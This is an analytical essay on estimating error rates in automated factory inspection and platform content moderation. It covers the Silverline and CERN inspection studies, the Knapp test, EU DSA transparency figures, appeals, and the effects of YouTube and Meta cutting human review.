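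Published results from semiconductor inspection can be just as hard to interpret. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cites a system by Haddad and colleagues that accepted good units with a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 99.44%. For every 1,000 good units, the system would accept 994, along with about 18 defective ones. Those 18 would be 1.8% of the defective units if the test included 1,000 of them, but 18% if it included only 100. The paper also warns that filtering false alarms too aggressively may suppress real defects.

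### The Silverline pilot

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at a factory in Turkey where Silverline makes kitchen hoods. The researchers work for Teknopar, which helped develop the system.

A camera above the line tracks each hood. When a hood has stood in the inspection area for more than three seconds, a robot arm moves a second camera over its glass and metal surfaces. A neural network checks these images for defects, marks suspicious regions on the operator's screen and sounds an alert. The operator decides whether to accept or reject the hood. A second robot tests the controls, and other equipment checks electrical safety and detects unusual motor noise.

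During installation, overhead lights caused glare and shadows on the shiny surfaces, which made the detector less accurate. The team added lights, moved existing ones, fitted an anti-glare lens to the camera and retrained the model on images taken in the new lighting. The robot couldn't reach some surfaces, so the team moved the camera platform and planned a new path. The two robots also used the same names for their software messages, and neither worked reliably until the team separated the two sets of messages.

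After these changes, the detector still often mistook the lit button icons on white hoods for defects. These false alarms accounted for most of its remaining errors, and its overall accuracy was about 85%.

Ünal and colleagues don't report a separate miss rate. If more than half of the errors were false alarms, misses made up less than 7.5% of all the detector's decisions. But if only one decision in ten involved a real defect, the detector could still have missed most of the defects.

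The team considered 85% acceptable for a pilot because an operator checks every flagged region. That check can correct false alarms, but operators can catch missed defects only if they also examine the rest of the hood. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the product 82% fewer times than before. The paper's summary calls this a reduction in viewing time, but the results describe the number of looks. One aim was to reduce eye strain by having operators look less, but this also gives them fewer chances to notice defects the camera missed.

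The time for a quality check fell from 82 to 61 seconds per hood, and the number of operators at the station fell from three to one. These reductions were not due to the inspection system alone, because the pilot also automated other tests. Operators reported significantly lower mental demand. In interviews, several said they felt less involved in the work and were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI. The paper doesn't report how many defective hoods left the factory before and after the change, so it doesn't show whether the faster process was as good at finding defects.

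### A line where people counted the misses

The silicon sensors for a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory, provide one of the more complete records. For *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface*, people labelled every one of 5,030 images from 15 sensors that the software had inspected after it went into use. The published percentages imply these approximate counts:

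| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch, dust or other anomaly | 460 | 12 | 472 |
| Normal | 285 | 4,273 | 4,558 |
| Total | 745 | 4,285 | 5,030 |

The software caught 97.5% of the anomalies and saved the inspector from reviewing 85% of the images. Ten of the 12 misses were faint scratches and small dust particles, and the other two were kinds of anomaly the software had not encountered before.

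The count depends on the people who labelled the images. The same paper describes manual inspection of these sensors as tiring and prone to error, so they may have missed some anomalies too. If they tended to miss the same faint marks as the software, the true miss rate is higher than 2.5%.

The study also tested learning from normal items alone outside the laboratory. The system begins with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce images of normal sensors. It reproduces unfamiliar marks badly, so a large difference between the original image and the copy suggests an anomaly. When the researchers relied on this difference alone, they missed 27% of the image patches with anomalies and flagged 37% of the normal ones. They got usable results only after adding a classifier trained on labelled examples of anomalies.

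For these 15 sensors, the 10% sample of unflagged images described in the first section would contain about 430 images and, on average, about one of the 12 misses. It would have about a 28% chance of containing none. The factory or laboratory has to combine many such samples to estimate the miss rate with any precision. This would take much longer on a line where defects are rarer than in the sensor images, 9% of which showed an anomaly.

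### Testing a machine against people

Makers of injectable medicines have a standard method for deciding whether a machine can replace human inspectors. According to *The Role of Visual Inspection in the Release of Parenterals*, official standards require these manufacturers to inspect every container for defects such as visible particles. But chance partly determines whether a particular inspector notices a particle. A review by See of research since the 1950s similarly reports that no defect is detected by all inspectors.

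The Knapp test takes this into account by measuring how often people reject each container. Knapp and Kushner (1980), in *Generalized Methodology For Evaluation of Parenteral Inspection Procedures*, introduced the method. In an example from A3P (2023), a pharmaceutical industry association, five inspectors each examine the same set of containers ten times. This gives 50 decisions per container, which determine its category:

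- **Accept zone:** people reject the container less than 30% of the time.
- **Grey zone:** they reject it at least 30% but less than 70% of the time.
- **Reject zone:** they reject it at least 70% of the time.

People's average rejection rate in the reject zone becomes the minimum for the machine. If people reject the zone's ten containers 85% of the time on average, the machine must also reject them at least 85% of the time over repeated inspections. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* gives the European Union's corresponding rule that automated inspection must be at least as good as manual inspection. The American guidelines also base their acceptance criteria on a Knapp test, according to BioPharm International.

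The method needs only a record of what people do with each container, not a correct answer for it. A platform could in principle test a classifier the same way, using posts that most moderators would remove.

A machine can pass the test even if it can't detect a type of particle that people would find most of the time. For example, if it always rejects nine of the ten containers but never rejects the tenth, which contains that particle, it scores 90% and beats the human average. Comparing results for each type and size of particle would reveal this serious weakness. ISPE, another pharmaceutical industry body, makes the related criticism that the Knapp method is poorly suited to detailed analysis of several factors at once.

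The zones are also less exact than they look. If the 50 decisions are independent, a container that people would reject 65% of the time in the long run still has more than a one-in-four chance of ending up in the reject zone. Borderline containers that enter the zone by chance make the human inspectors look slightly better than they are.

The reject-zone comparison does not measure how many good containers the machine throws away. *Automated Visual Inspection* explains that machines can detect much smaller particles than people can, so they often reject containers that an inspector would accept. They may also mistake air bubbles for defects. Conference slides from the Parenteral Drug Association (PDA, 2024) report unexpectedly high false-alarm rates in production, which engineers could not control until they had data from about 30 batches.

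### Looking for missed defects

Factories can look for missed defects in several ways, but each finds only some of them. The simplest is to send items with known defects through the machine. In *New Q&A concerning Visual Inspection*, a production manager at Roche Diagnostics describes a set of test containers that manufacturers run before and after each batch to check that the cameras work. The set usually contains no difficult samples, so it can reveal a broken camera but probably not a gradual decline in the machine's ability to detect faint defects.

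Harder test sets need realistic examples, which may be scarce. In the Sandia project that Buntz describes, some defects in ceramic parts appear in at most one part in a thousand. Engineers sometimes create defects by hitting a part with a hammer or drawing marks on it, but these help only if they look like defects from production. Sandia aims to detect more than 99% of defects. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 defective parts with no misses. Even then, detecting every hammer crack would not show that the system can also find discoloured patches.

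Checking a random sample of passed items avoids the need to make defective items, though it may take a very large sample to find any defects. Medicine makers routinely do this. The *Visual Inspection Guide* (2025), an industry guide, includes a manual check of samples against a limit on how many defects a batch may contain. If an inspector examines 200 containers from a batch and finds no defects, up to 1.5% of the batch could still be defective. The inspector can also miss defects in the sample.

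Later production steps can catch other defects that the software missed. At CERN, visual inspection comes before an electrical test at up to 1,000 volts. If a sensor fails that test, engineers can go back to its images and look for a scratch that the software overlooked. An electrical test doesn't depend on the camera, but a weak solder joint may pass it and then break after a year of use.

Customer returns can reveal such delayed failures if the factory can match the returned product to its original inspection. The Silverline system keeps timestamped images and test results, which would let engineers check whether the camera had recorded the fault. Returns still undercount missed defects, because many customers repair, discard or put up with a defective product. Returns also arrive too late to protect anyone who bought a product from the same batch.

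Any of these checks can go out of date. *Q&As on Automated Visual Inspection (AVI)* explains that a machine's qualification shows only how it performed at one time. A factory therefore needs to repeat its tests after changing the product, camera, software or threshold. Lighting also matters. *Engineering Framework for Intelligent Vision Inspection Systems (EF-IVIS)* (Rysiński and Jancarczyk, 2026) cites an experiment in which how well a vision system recognised shapes and colours changed under white, red, green and blue light, even though the camera did not move.

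Retesting only after known changes would not have been enough on the Siemens board line, where nobody knew what had changed or when. A factory in that position also needs regular tests on recent products, but there is little direct evidence on how often to run them. Rysiński and Jancarczyk acknowledge that their validation recommendations rest mainly on established engineering principles and comparisons between studies, and that nobody has yet tested the full framework independently.

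## Platform statistics, appeals and outside checks

Large platforms publish much more about their moderation than factories do about their inspection lines. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires these platforms to report regularly. The first reports to use a common template appeared in February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025. Earlier reports used different file formats, labels and categories, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

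Platforms calculate the figures in these reports themselves. Users who appeal, independent dispute bodies and the police can check some decisions from outside, but none of them examines a random sample.

### Removals and reviewers

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU during those six months. According to Social Media Today, automated systems acted on 93.8% of the violating content without human review, and TikTok said 97.6% of automated decisions were correct. These figures imply about 105 million automated removals, about 2.5 million of them wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day.

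TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically, according to Social Media Today (2026). It reported only 27.8 million removals for the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025), but the two totals aren't comparable. The 2025 figure covers violations of TikTok's Community Guidelines, while the 2026 figure also includes advertisements, shop listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

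TikTok had 3,738 human moderators for the EU in that latest report, up from 3,674 in the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) analysed the files of eight large social media platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* and found that YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who aren't tied to any particular language, without explaining the figure. Facebook and Instagram share Meta's moderators, some of whom also review Spanish or Portuguese posts from outside the EU. X listed slightly more moderators proficient in English than it listed in total.

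These headcounts are a poor measure of how much checking people do. If people took part in the other 6.2% of TikTok's removals, they worked on about 7 million, or roughly 15 per moderator per working day. At the 30 seconds per post assumed earlier, these would take each moderator less than eight minutes a day. The moderators presumably spend most of their time on user reports, appeals and posts they leave up, but the headcount doesn't show how they divide it.

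### What platforms mean by accuracy

The template has fields for the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave a post alone. The first three columns of figures in the table come from the platforms' files, as Trujillo and colleagues list them. The last column is the share of all posts that would have to be violating for the other three figures to be consistent with one another.

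| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| YouTube, without ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The last column can be worked out from an example of 1,000 violating posts on TikTok. With a recall of 93.8%, the software catches 938 and misses 62. With a precision of 97.6%, it also makes about 23 false alarms, for a total of 85 mistakes. An accuracy of 91.8% means that 8.2% of all decisions are mistakes, so there are about 1,037 decisions. Only about 14 of them can be correct decisions to leave an acceptable post alone.

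The same steps for Facebook give 480 misses and about 22 false alarms per 1,000 violating posts. For the accuracy to round to 100%, Facebook's software must have made at least 100,000 decisions for every 1,000 violating posts, nearly all about acceptable posts. Its accuracy figure therefore comes mostly from ordinary posts that it correctly ignored. TikTok's figure includes hardly any of those, so its lower accuracy doesn't mean that its software is worse.

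YouTube's figures are the strangest, because software that never flagged anything would be about as accurate, like the earlier dummy model that dismissed every flag. A recall of 0.15% would normally mean that the software missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations, so YouTube may have used an unusual definition. For advertisements, it reported a recall of 99.96%.

TikTok's reported recall of 93.8% is also questionable because it is identical to the share of violating content that TikTok's systems acted on without human review. TikTok may have divided its automated removals by all its removals and reported the result as recall. If so, the figure leaves out every violation that neither the software nor a person found, and the true recall could be much lower. TikTok's accuracy figure includes very few acceptable posts, which also suggests that the company counted mainly content it had removed.

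Snapchat reported a precision of 94%, a recall of 95% and an accuracy of 84%. These figures can't all describe the same set of posts, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 89.5%. Snapchat may have averaged each figure separately, for example across countries. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the company's original report in April, so later figures may differ.

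Platforms also have to break these figures down by the EU's 24 official languages, because a good overall score can hide poor results in a less widely spoken language. Facebook and Instagram did this, but X covered only seven languages, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead. A country's figure can combine several languages, which makes it harder to tell which language the software fails in.

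### Why precision needs recall beside it

Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, distinguishes counts of what a system did, such as removals and appeals, from measures such as precision and recall, which require someone to judge whether the system was right. Davy, a former data scientist on the safety team at the design company Canva, argues that platforms already calculate these measures internally and should publish them. He links precision to freedom of expression, since it shows how much legitimate content a platform blocks, and recall to users' safety.

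Facebook's European figures show why both precision and recall are necessary. A user who knew only that precision was 96% would conclude that the software rarely makes mistakes, but it misses nearly half of the violating posts. A platform can also raise its precision by raising the threshold, though this lowers recall.

Davy criticises Meta for not publishing its own estimates of precision, but Meta now does. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company says more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. By mid-2026 the figures were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These figures are lower than the 96% and 97% in the European files, but they cover all removals worldwide, while the European figures cover only automated moderation in the EU.

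Meta also describes the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of all content on the two platforms. This figure is much lower than one removal in ten because its denominator includes all the posts Meta never removed. Users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, and 0.1% of every 100 billion is 100 million.

An average can also hide a brief rise in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that the number of false alarms more than doubled during "a very brief period" in late 2025 because of a bug. Meta says its rate of mistakes stayed the same outside that period.

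Meta gives a worldwide figure for precision but no matching figure for recall. It also publishes prevalence, which in its reports measures the violating content that people still see after moderation, not the share of posts that violate the rules before any check. On Facebook, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits the drop to language models that it deployed to close gaps in enforcement.

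Prevalence can show whether users encounter more or less violating content, but not what share of it the platform catches. It also falls when people post fewer violations, and it can change when the labels change. Meta attributed several increases in 2025 largely to new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples. Meta has also begun to use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, they may miss the same violations, just as both checks in the earlier calculation missed hidden defects.

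### The reports and the decision database disagree

Since 2023, the EU has also run a public database of individual moderation decisions. For each decision to restrict a user's content or account, a platform must submit a record of its reason and whether it used automation. The eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied submitted 630 million of these records for the second half of 2025.

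The database's categories now match those in the new template, so anyone can compare the two. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms and conditions. The totals should be the same in both.

| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
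| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |
| X | 20.9 million | None |

TikTok therefore has three totals for the same six months: 112 million removals, 169 million actions and 259 million actions. The removal total may be lower than the other two because platforms also take other actions, such as suspending an account or showing a post to fewer people. That wouldn't explain the gap of nearly 90 million between the two counts of actions.

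In some cases, the database shows more actions than the platform's own report. Snapchat recorded about 1.76 million actions following notices of illegal content from users and organisations in the database, but only 2,961 in its report. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams or procedures produce the two sets of figures.

The contradictions about automation matter most for human oversight. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, described how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues found the same contradiction in the new reports. Meta has therefore given two different accounts of how often a person checks Facebook's removals.

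X marked nearly all its database records as fully manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because most of the decisions took effect on the day the content was created. Pinterest described 99% of its decisions in the database as partly automated, but its report gave a very high share of fully automated decisions. Platforms may interpret terms such as "partially automated" differently, and Trujillo and colleagues recommend that the Commission define them more precisely.

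Records can also take weeks to reach the database. Half of X's records arrived more than 30 days after the decision, and half of TikTok's arrived more than 17 days after.

Even if every total matched, nobody could tell from the two sources whether the decisions were right, because platforms write both and the database contains no posts. Tessa and colleagues propose that regulators or approved researchers obtain the original posts from the platform and compare them with the records. They suggest using AI to classify the posts because there are so many. The AI would also make mistakes, so people would still need to judge a sample.

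### Fifty million reversals

Users in the EU can appeal to the platform against a decision that affects their content or account. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, or 30% of the 165 million that users appealed. This rate covers only appealed decisions. Platforms make many more, and the eight above recorded 630 million in just six months.

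Knowing the reversal rate barely narrows down the error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, users appeal 100 of the removals, and the platform decides every appeal correctly, reversing 30. This 30% reversal rate is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 3%, if all 900 unappealed removals were right, to 93%, if they were all wrong, though neither extreme is likely.

People are more likely to appeal when they believe a decision is wrong, so the share of appeals that succeed should be higher than the share of all removals that are wrong. But many people with a good case never appeal. They may not know how, may not care about an old comment, or may not expect anyone to listen. Davy notes that the tendency to appeal varies considerably between people and groups, so the platform can't correct for it with a fixed multiplier.

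In his example, the number of items Meta acted on for adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that Meta was removing more acceptable posts, though the figures can't show how many.

Reversals can be used to estimate a rough minimum number of wrongful removals. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* relays TikTok's figures that it removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and restored 8.4 million after further review. If those restorations were right and were all of videos removed in the same quarter, at least 4.8% of the removals were wrong. This is about twice the 2.4% error rate that TikTok gave for automated decisions in the EU, although the two figures cover different regions and types of content.

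The Commission also reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms rather than removing content that someone had reported as illegal. A platform that reverses a decision is therefore usually revising how it applied its own rules. The original decision was not necessarily a clear mistake, since moderators can disagree about the same post, as they did on Reddit.

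### Disputes that an outside body examined

A user who disagrees with a platform can also go to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report*. Most were about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. About 12,400 fell within the centre's remit and contained enough information to proceed.

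The centre asks the platform for the disputed post and decides whether the platform followed its own policies. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases in which it could examine the content:

| Type of dispute | Cases examined | Disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| Of these, reported as hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
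| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

If a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. It made 7,378 default decisions, 72% of the total. Including them would raise the share of decisions against platforms from 59% to 88%, although the centre hadn't examined the content in those cases.

The 59% figure depends heavily on which decisions people dispute. Nearly half of the examined cases concern alleged hate speech that platforms left up. In the remaining cases, the centre disagreed with the platforms 48% of the time. If more people had disputed removals and fewer had disputed hate speech, the figure would have been lower even if the platforms had moderated in the same way.

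Many of the disputes about hate speech came from organisations that search for violating posts. Three of them account for more than 1,000 of the examined cases. Another, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments after a single football match, and the centre disagreed with Meta in all 20 it had examined. Because these organisations choose posts they think break the rules, the 70% doesn't measure what share of all reported posts a platform wrongly leaves up, or what share of hate speech platforms miss.

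The disputes are more useful for finding where moderation fails. The Slovak group digiQ submitted mainly hate speech in Slovak, and the centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of the cases it examined. This gives a platform good reason to test its classifier on a random sample of Slovak posts, though the figure isn't an error rate for Slovak either. Unlike appeals against removals, dispute bodies can reveal violating posts that a platform left up.

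The centre depends on platforms' cooperation to examine account suspensions. More than 14,000 people asked it to review a suspension, and over 5,000 of these requests fell within its remit, but it examined fewer than 150. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible cases. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the post that led to the suspension, or sent the user's profile description instead.

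The 35% disagreement rate for suspensions is therefore especially hard to interpret. Users chose which suspensions to dispute, and the centre could judge only those for which it received the content. Platforms may find it easier to supply a post when the violation is obvious and their records are complete, and if so, the true rate among disputed suspensions would be higher than 35%. It could also be lower, because the missing cases might include many accounts suspended for repeated violations.

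The centre's decisions aren't binding, so a ruling alone doesn't restore a post or an account. The centre had communicated more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three organisations, but knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. It took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute, by which time many posts would have few viewers left.

To estimate error rates, a dispute body would also have to review a random sample of decisions, including posts that platforms left up.

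### Child-abuse reports and the police

Police can provide another outside check when platforms report suspected child sexual abuse. Meta sends such reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2 million in the third quarter of 2025 and over 2.6 million in the fourth. These totals don't show how many reports were accurate.

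Police in Ireland, Germany or Switzerland can examine the reported material themselves, but they have to decide whether it is criminal under their own country's law, which is a different question from whether the platform identified it correctly. A sexualised drawing of a child, for example, may break a platform's rules and still be legal in the country that receives the report. If a platform reports a family photograph of a toddler in the bath, however, it has made a mistake. Some reports may also contain too little information for officers to judge.

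Suppose police receive 1,000 reports and find evidence of a crime in 500. Of the other 500, 300 show material that breaks the platform's rules but is legal locally, 100 contain too little information to judge, and 100 show innocent family photographs. The platform's precision is about 89%, not 50%, because it was right in 800 of the 900 reports that the police could judge. However, the police would still have received reports about 100 innocent people.

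Police would also need to count distinct images, not just reports. Over 1.6 million of Meta's reports in the third quarter concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared. If someone adds an innocent picture to a hash bank by mistake, every copy can trigger another report, so one human error may account for thousands of false alarms. Police figures can't measure recall because they cover only flagged items.

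## What happened when platforms cut human review

Statistics from a single period can't show how much human review adds to a platform's decisions. A sudden change gives outsiders a better chance to find out, because they can compare figures from before and after. Researchers call this a natural experiment because they didn't arrange the change. YouTube cut human review in 2020. Meta cut back its automated removals in 2025, the opposite kind of change, and then cut human review in 2026. Both companies changed other things at the same time, which makes the results harder to interpret.

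Comparable evidence from factories is scarce. The Silverline pilot cut staff at one station, but its published results don't cover missed defects. TikTok's European reports don't provide another case, because the total number of EU moderators it reported rose slightly between late 2025 and mid-2026, though cuts at a single office might not show up in that total.

### YouTube in spring 2020

In March 2020, YouTube said it would rely more on machine learning while the pandemic kept reviewers at home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), April to June was the first full quarter under this arrangement, and the company removed more videos than in any previous quarter.

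Normally, the software sent potentially harmful videos to reviewers. With fewer of them working, YouTube could either limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle or "cast a wider net" and accept more wrongful removals, according to the news site MyJoyOnline. It chose the second option and took down more of the videos in the review band that no longer had a reviewer. The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* quotes the company as saying that it "accepted a lower level of accuracy". Removals more than tripled in sensitive areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where a missed video can do great harm.

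The first three rows of the table give YouTube's counts, and the others follow from them.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | Over 11 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | Over 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | Just over 41,000 | Over 160,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | About 3% | About 3% |
| Reinstatements as a share of appeals | 25% | 49% |
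| Reinstatements as a share of removals | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. If people with wrongly removed videos were equally likely to appeal and win in both quarters, the share of removals that were wrong roughly doubled, and the number of wrongful removals nearly quadrupled. The true error rates could be much higher than those in the last row of the table, because most uploaders never appealed.

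Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports that YouTube reinstated "double the amount" of appealed content. The counts show almost four times as many reinstatements, so "double" probably refers to the share of appeals that succeeded.

Some of the increase may have come from the appeals process. YouTube added staff to handle appeals, and some of the videos it reinstated in the second quarter may have been appealed in the first. Lockdowns may also have changed what people uploaded. Because YouTube cut human review and began removing videos more readily at the same time, the figures can't show what would have happened if it had kept its usual standard for removal.

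The counts also leave out the main benefit, the number of harmful videos that a more cautious policy would have left up. Axios reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views and another 24% had between one and ten. Software can therefore remove many videos before more than a few people watch them, which human reviewers working through a queue would struggle to do. The low view counts may also help explain why so few uploaders appealed.

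People still corrected mistakes during this period, but they did more of that work after YouTube had removed a video and its uploader had complained. YouTube later brought back more human moderators. YouGov, summarising a Financial Times report, describes the automated systems as "over-zealous". Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said computers lacked people's ability to understand the cultural context and nuance of a claim.

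### Meta's higher threshold in 2025

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company's automated filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations. Meta would act on lesser violations only after someone reported the post. Kayyali quotes him as saying that the filters would also "require much higher confidence before taking down content". Another Meta executive, Joel Kaplan, said that scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes", according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

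A higher threshold should produce fewer false alarms and more misses. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had cut its weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. But a platform can make fewer mistakes simply by removing less. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, Meta halved the amount of harmful content its software removed automatically.

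If all removals halved while mistakes fell by three-quarters, the share of removals that were wrong would also halve, for example from 20% to 10%. If removals fell by three-quarters too, that share would not change. Meta first published its worldwide precision for the third quarter of 2025, so there is no matching figure from before the change.

Meta also changed what counted as a violation. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its restrictions on speech about gender and sexual identity, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) describes. Posts that the new rules allow don't count as violations, so the prevalence of violations could stay level while users saw more posts that Meta would once have removed.

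Meta reported that prevalence did stay level in most areas. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception, and Meta gave a different explanation each time it rose or fell:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | Rose | Changes that Meta made to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | Rose, to 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and procedures, which affected labelling |
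| October–December 2025 | Fell to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April–June 2026 | Rose to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first explanation is the most useful here because Meta itself linked its effort to make fewer mistakes to an increase in violent content. Outsiders have no data to check any of the four. The last rise also came after Meta had begun moving to language models. Instagram saw an equally large rise, which could fit either real-world events or a change in the software both platforms use.

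The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, looked for abusive Facebook comments aimed at American lawmakers before and after the 2025 change. Ynetnews reports that hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying and harassment from 15,700 to 39,900. Threats against President Trump rose from 800 to 1,900. The group attributes the increase to Meta's decision to proactively search for fewer violations. However, a new government had also taken office, and people may have written more comments to politicians. The share of comments that were abusive would be a better measure.

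Meta now waits for reports before acting on lesser violations, so its policy depends on how well it handles those reports. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested this by reporting 150 accounts and 103 posts through Instagram's standard system. Instagram removed 11 of the accounts and eight of the posts, or 7.5% of the total, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). In 20 cases, Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report.

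The low removal rate doesn't prove that Instagram wrongly left up the other 234 items. The researchers chose what to report, and they may define hate and extremism more broadly than Meta's rules do. The 20 replies are stronger evidence of a problem because they concern a lack of review rather than a disagreement about the rules.

### Language models replace reviewers in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and depend less on outside firms. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied human moderators. By June, according to the Financial Times report described in the first section, language models had replaced people for about half of all review requests.

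Meta says it compares each model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the model only if it consistently outperforms existing methods. In early tests, one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which review teams had caught. Another found more than twice as many cases of adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says AI cut user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people by 80%. This figure is useful because it comes from user reports, not Meta's own labels.

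Meta later claimed that its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers on average and caught 10% more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that these results are internal and haven't been independently verified, and that the accounts Infobae consulted don't include what counted as an error or which languages Meta tested. Meta has not published the test posts or the severity of the errors.

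Whether users are better off could depend on what Meta counts as an error. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 posts, half of which break the rules. They catch 400 violations, miss 100 and wrongly remove 100 acceptable posts, for a total of 200 errors. A model that catches 10% more violations catches 440 and misses 60. If it makes 13% fewer errors in total, it makes 174, of which 114 are wrongful removals, 14 more than the reviewers made. But if Meta counts only wrongful removals as errors, the model makes 87, which is 13 fewer than the reviewers.

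The model could also do badly in some languages even if its average is good. For example, it might make 20% fewer errors than people in the languages that account for 90% of reviews, and 50% more in the rest. If people are equally accurate in every language, the model would still make 13% fewer errors overall. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but a system can cover a language without judging posts in it accurately. In a language that the old software couldn't read, the new models may start to catch violations but also start to raise false alarms.

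An average that counts all errors equally would give the loss of one comment the same weight as the loss of an account. The total number of errors also depends on how many decisions the models make. If they make 13% fewer errors per decision but 15% more decisions, users experience about as many errors as before.

The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Results for one model don't necessarily apply to the other. The article also reports that the models learn from reviewers' past decisions, so they may repeat some of the reviewers' mistakes.

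The figures in the previous section show that Meta's precision hardly changed on Facebook and rose on Instagram between the third quarter of 2025 and the end of June 2026. This favours Meta's account, but the company measures precision itself, and the figures cover every kind of removal, not just decisions that language models took over from people. They also end before the later stages of the change.

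In November, several employees anonymously gave the Guardian a much less favourable account. According to Infobae, they said that some moderation teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size, and that the software often misread context and removed acceptable posts, especially in languages other than English. They added that each fault affects more users because software works faster than people. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* reports that one employee tried to discuss a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team was gone.

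These employees know the systems better than outsiders do, but they probably hear about failures more often than about correct decisions. Job losses among their colleagues may also have influenced their view. Their warnings and Meta's 13% figure could both be accurate if the models do well on average but badly in particular languages.

### What counts of takedowns can show

The campaign group Repro Uncensored records online restrictions on reproductive health organisations, LGBT groups and others. *Our Investigation on Meta's Global Censorship of Abortion Advice and Queer Content* (Repro Uncensored, 2025) reports 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and includes a Guardian article that puts the 2024 total at 81. The group recorded 657 in the first half of 2026.

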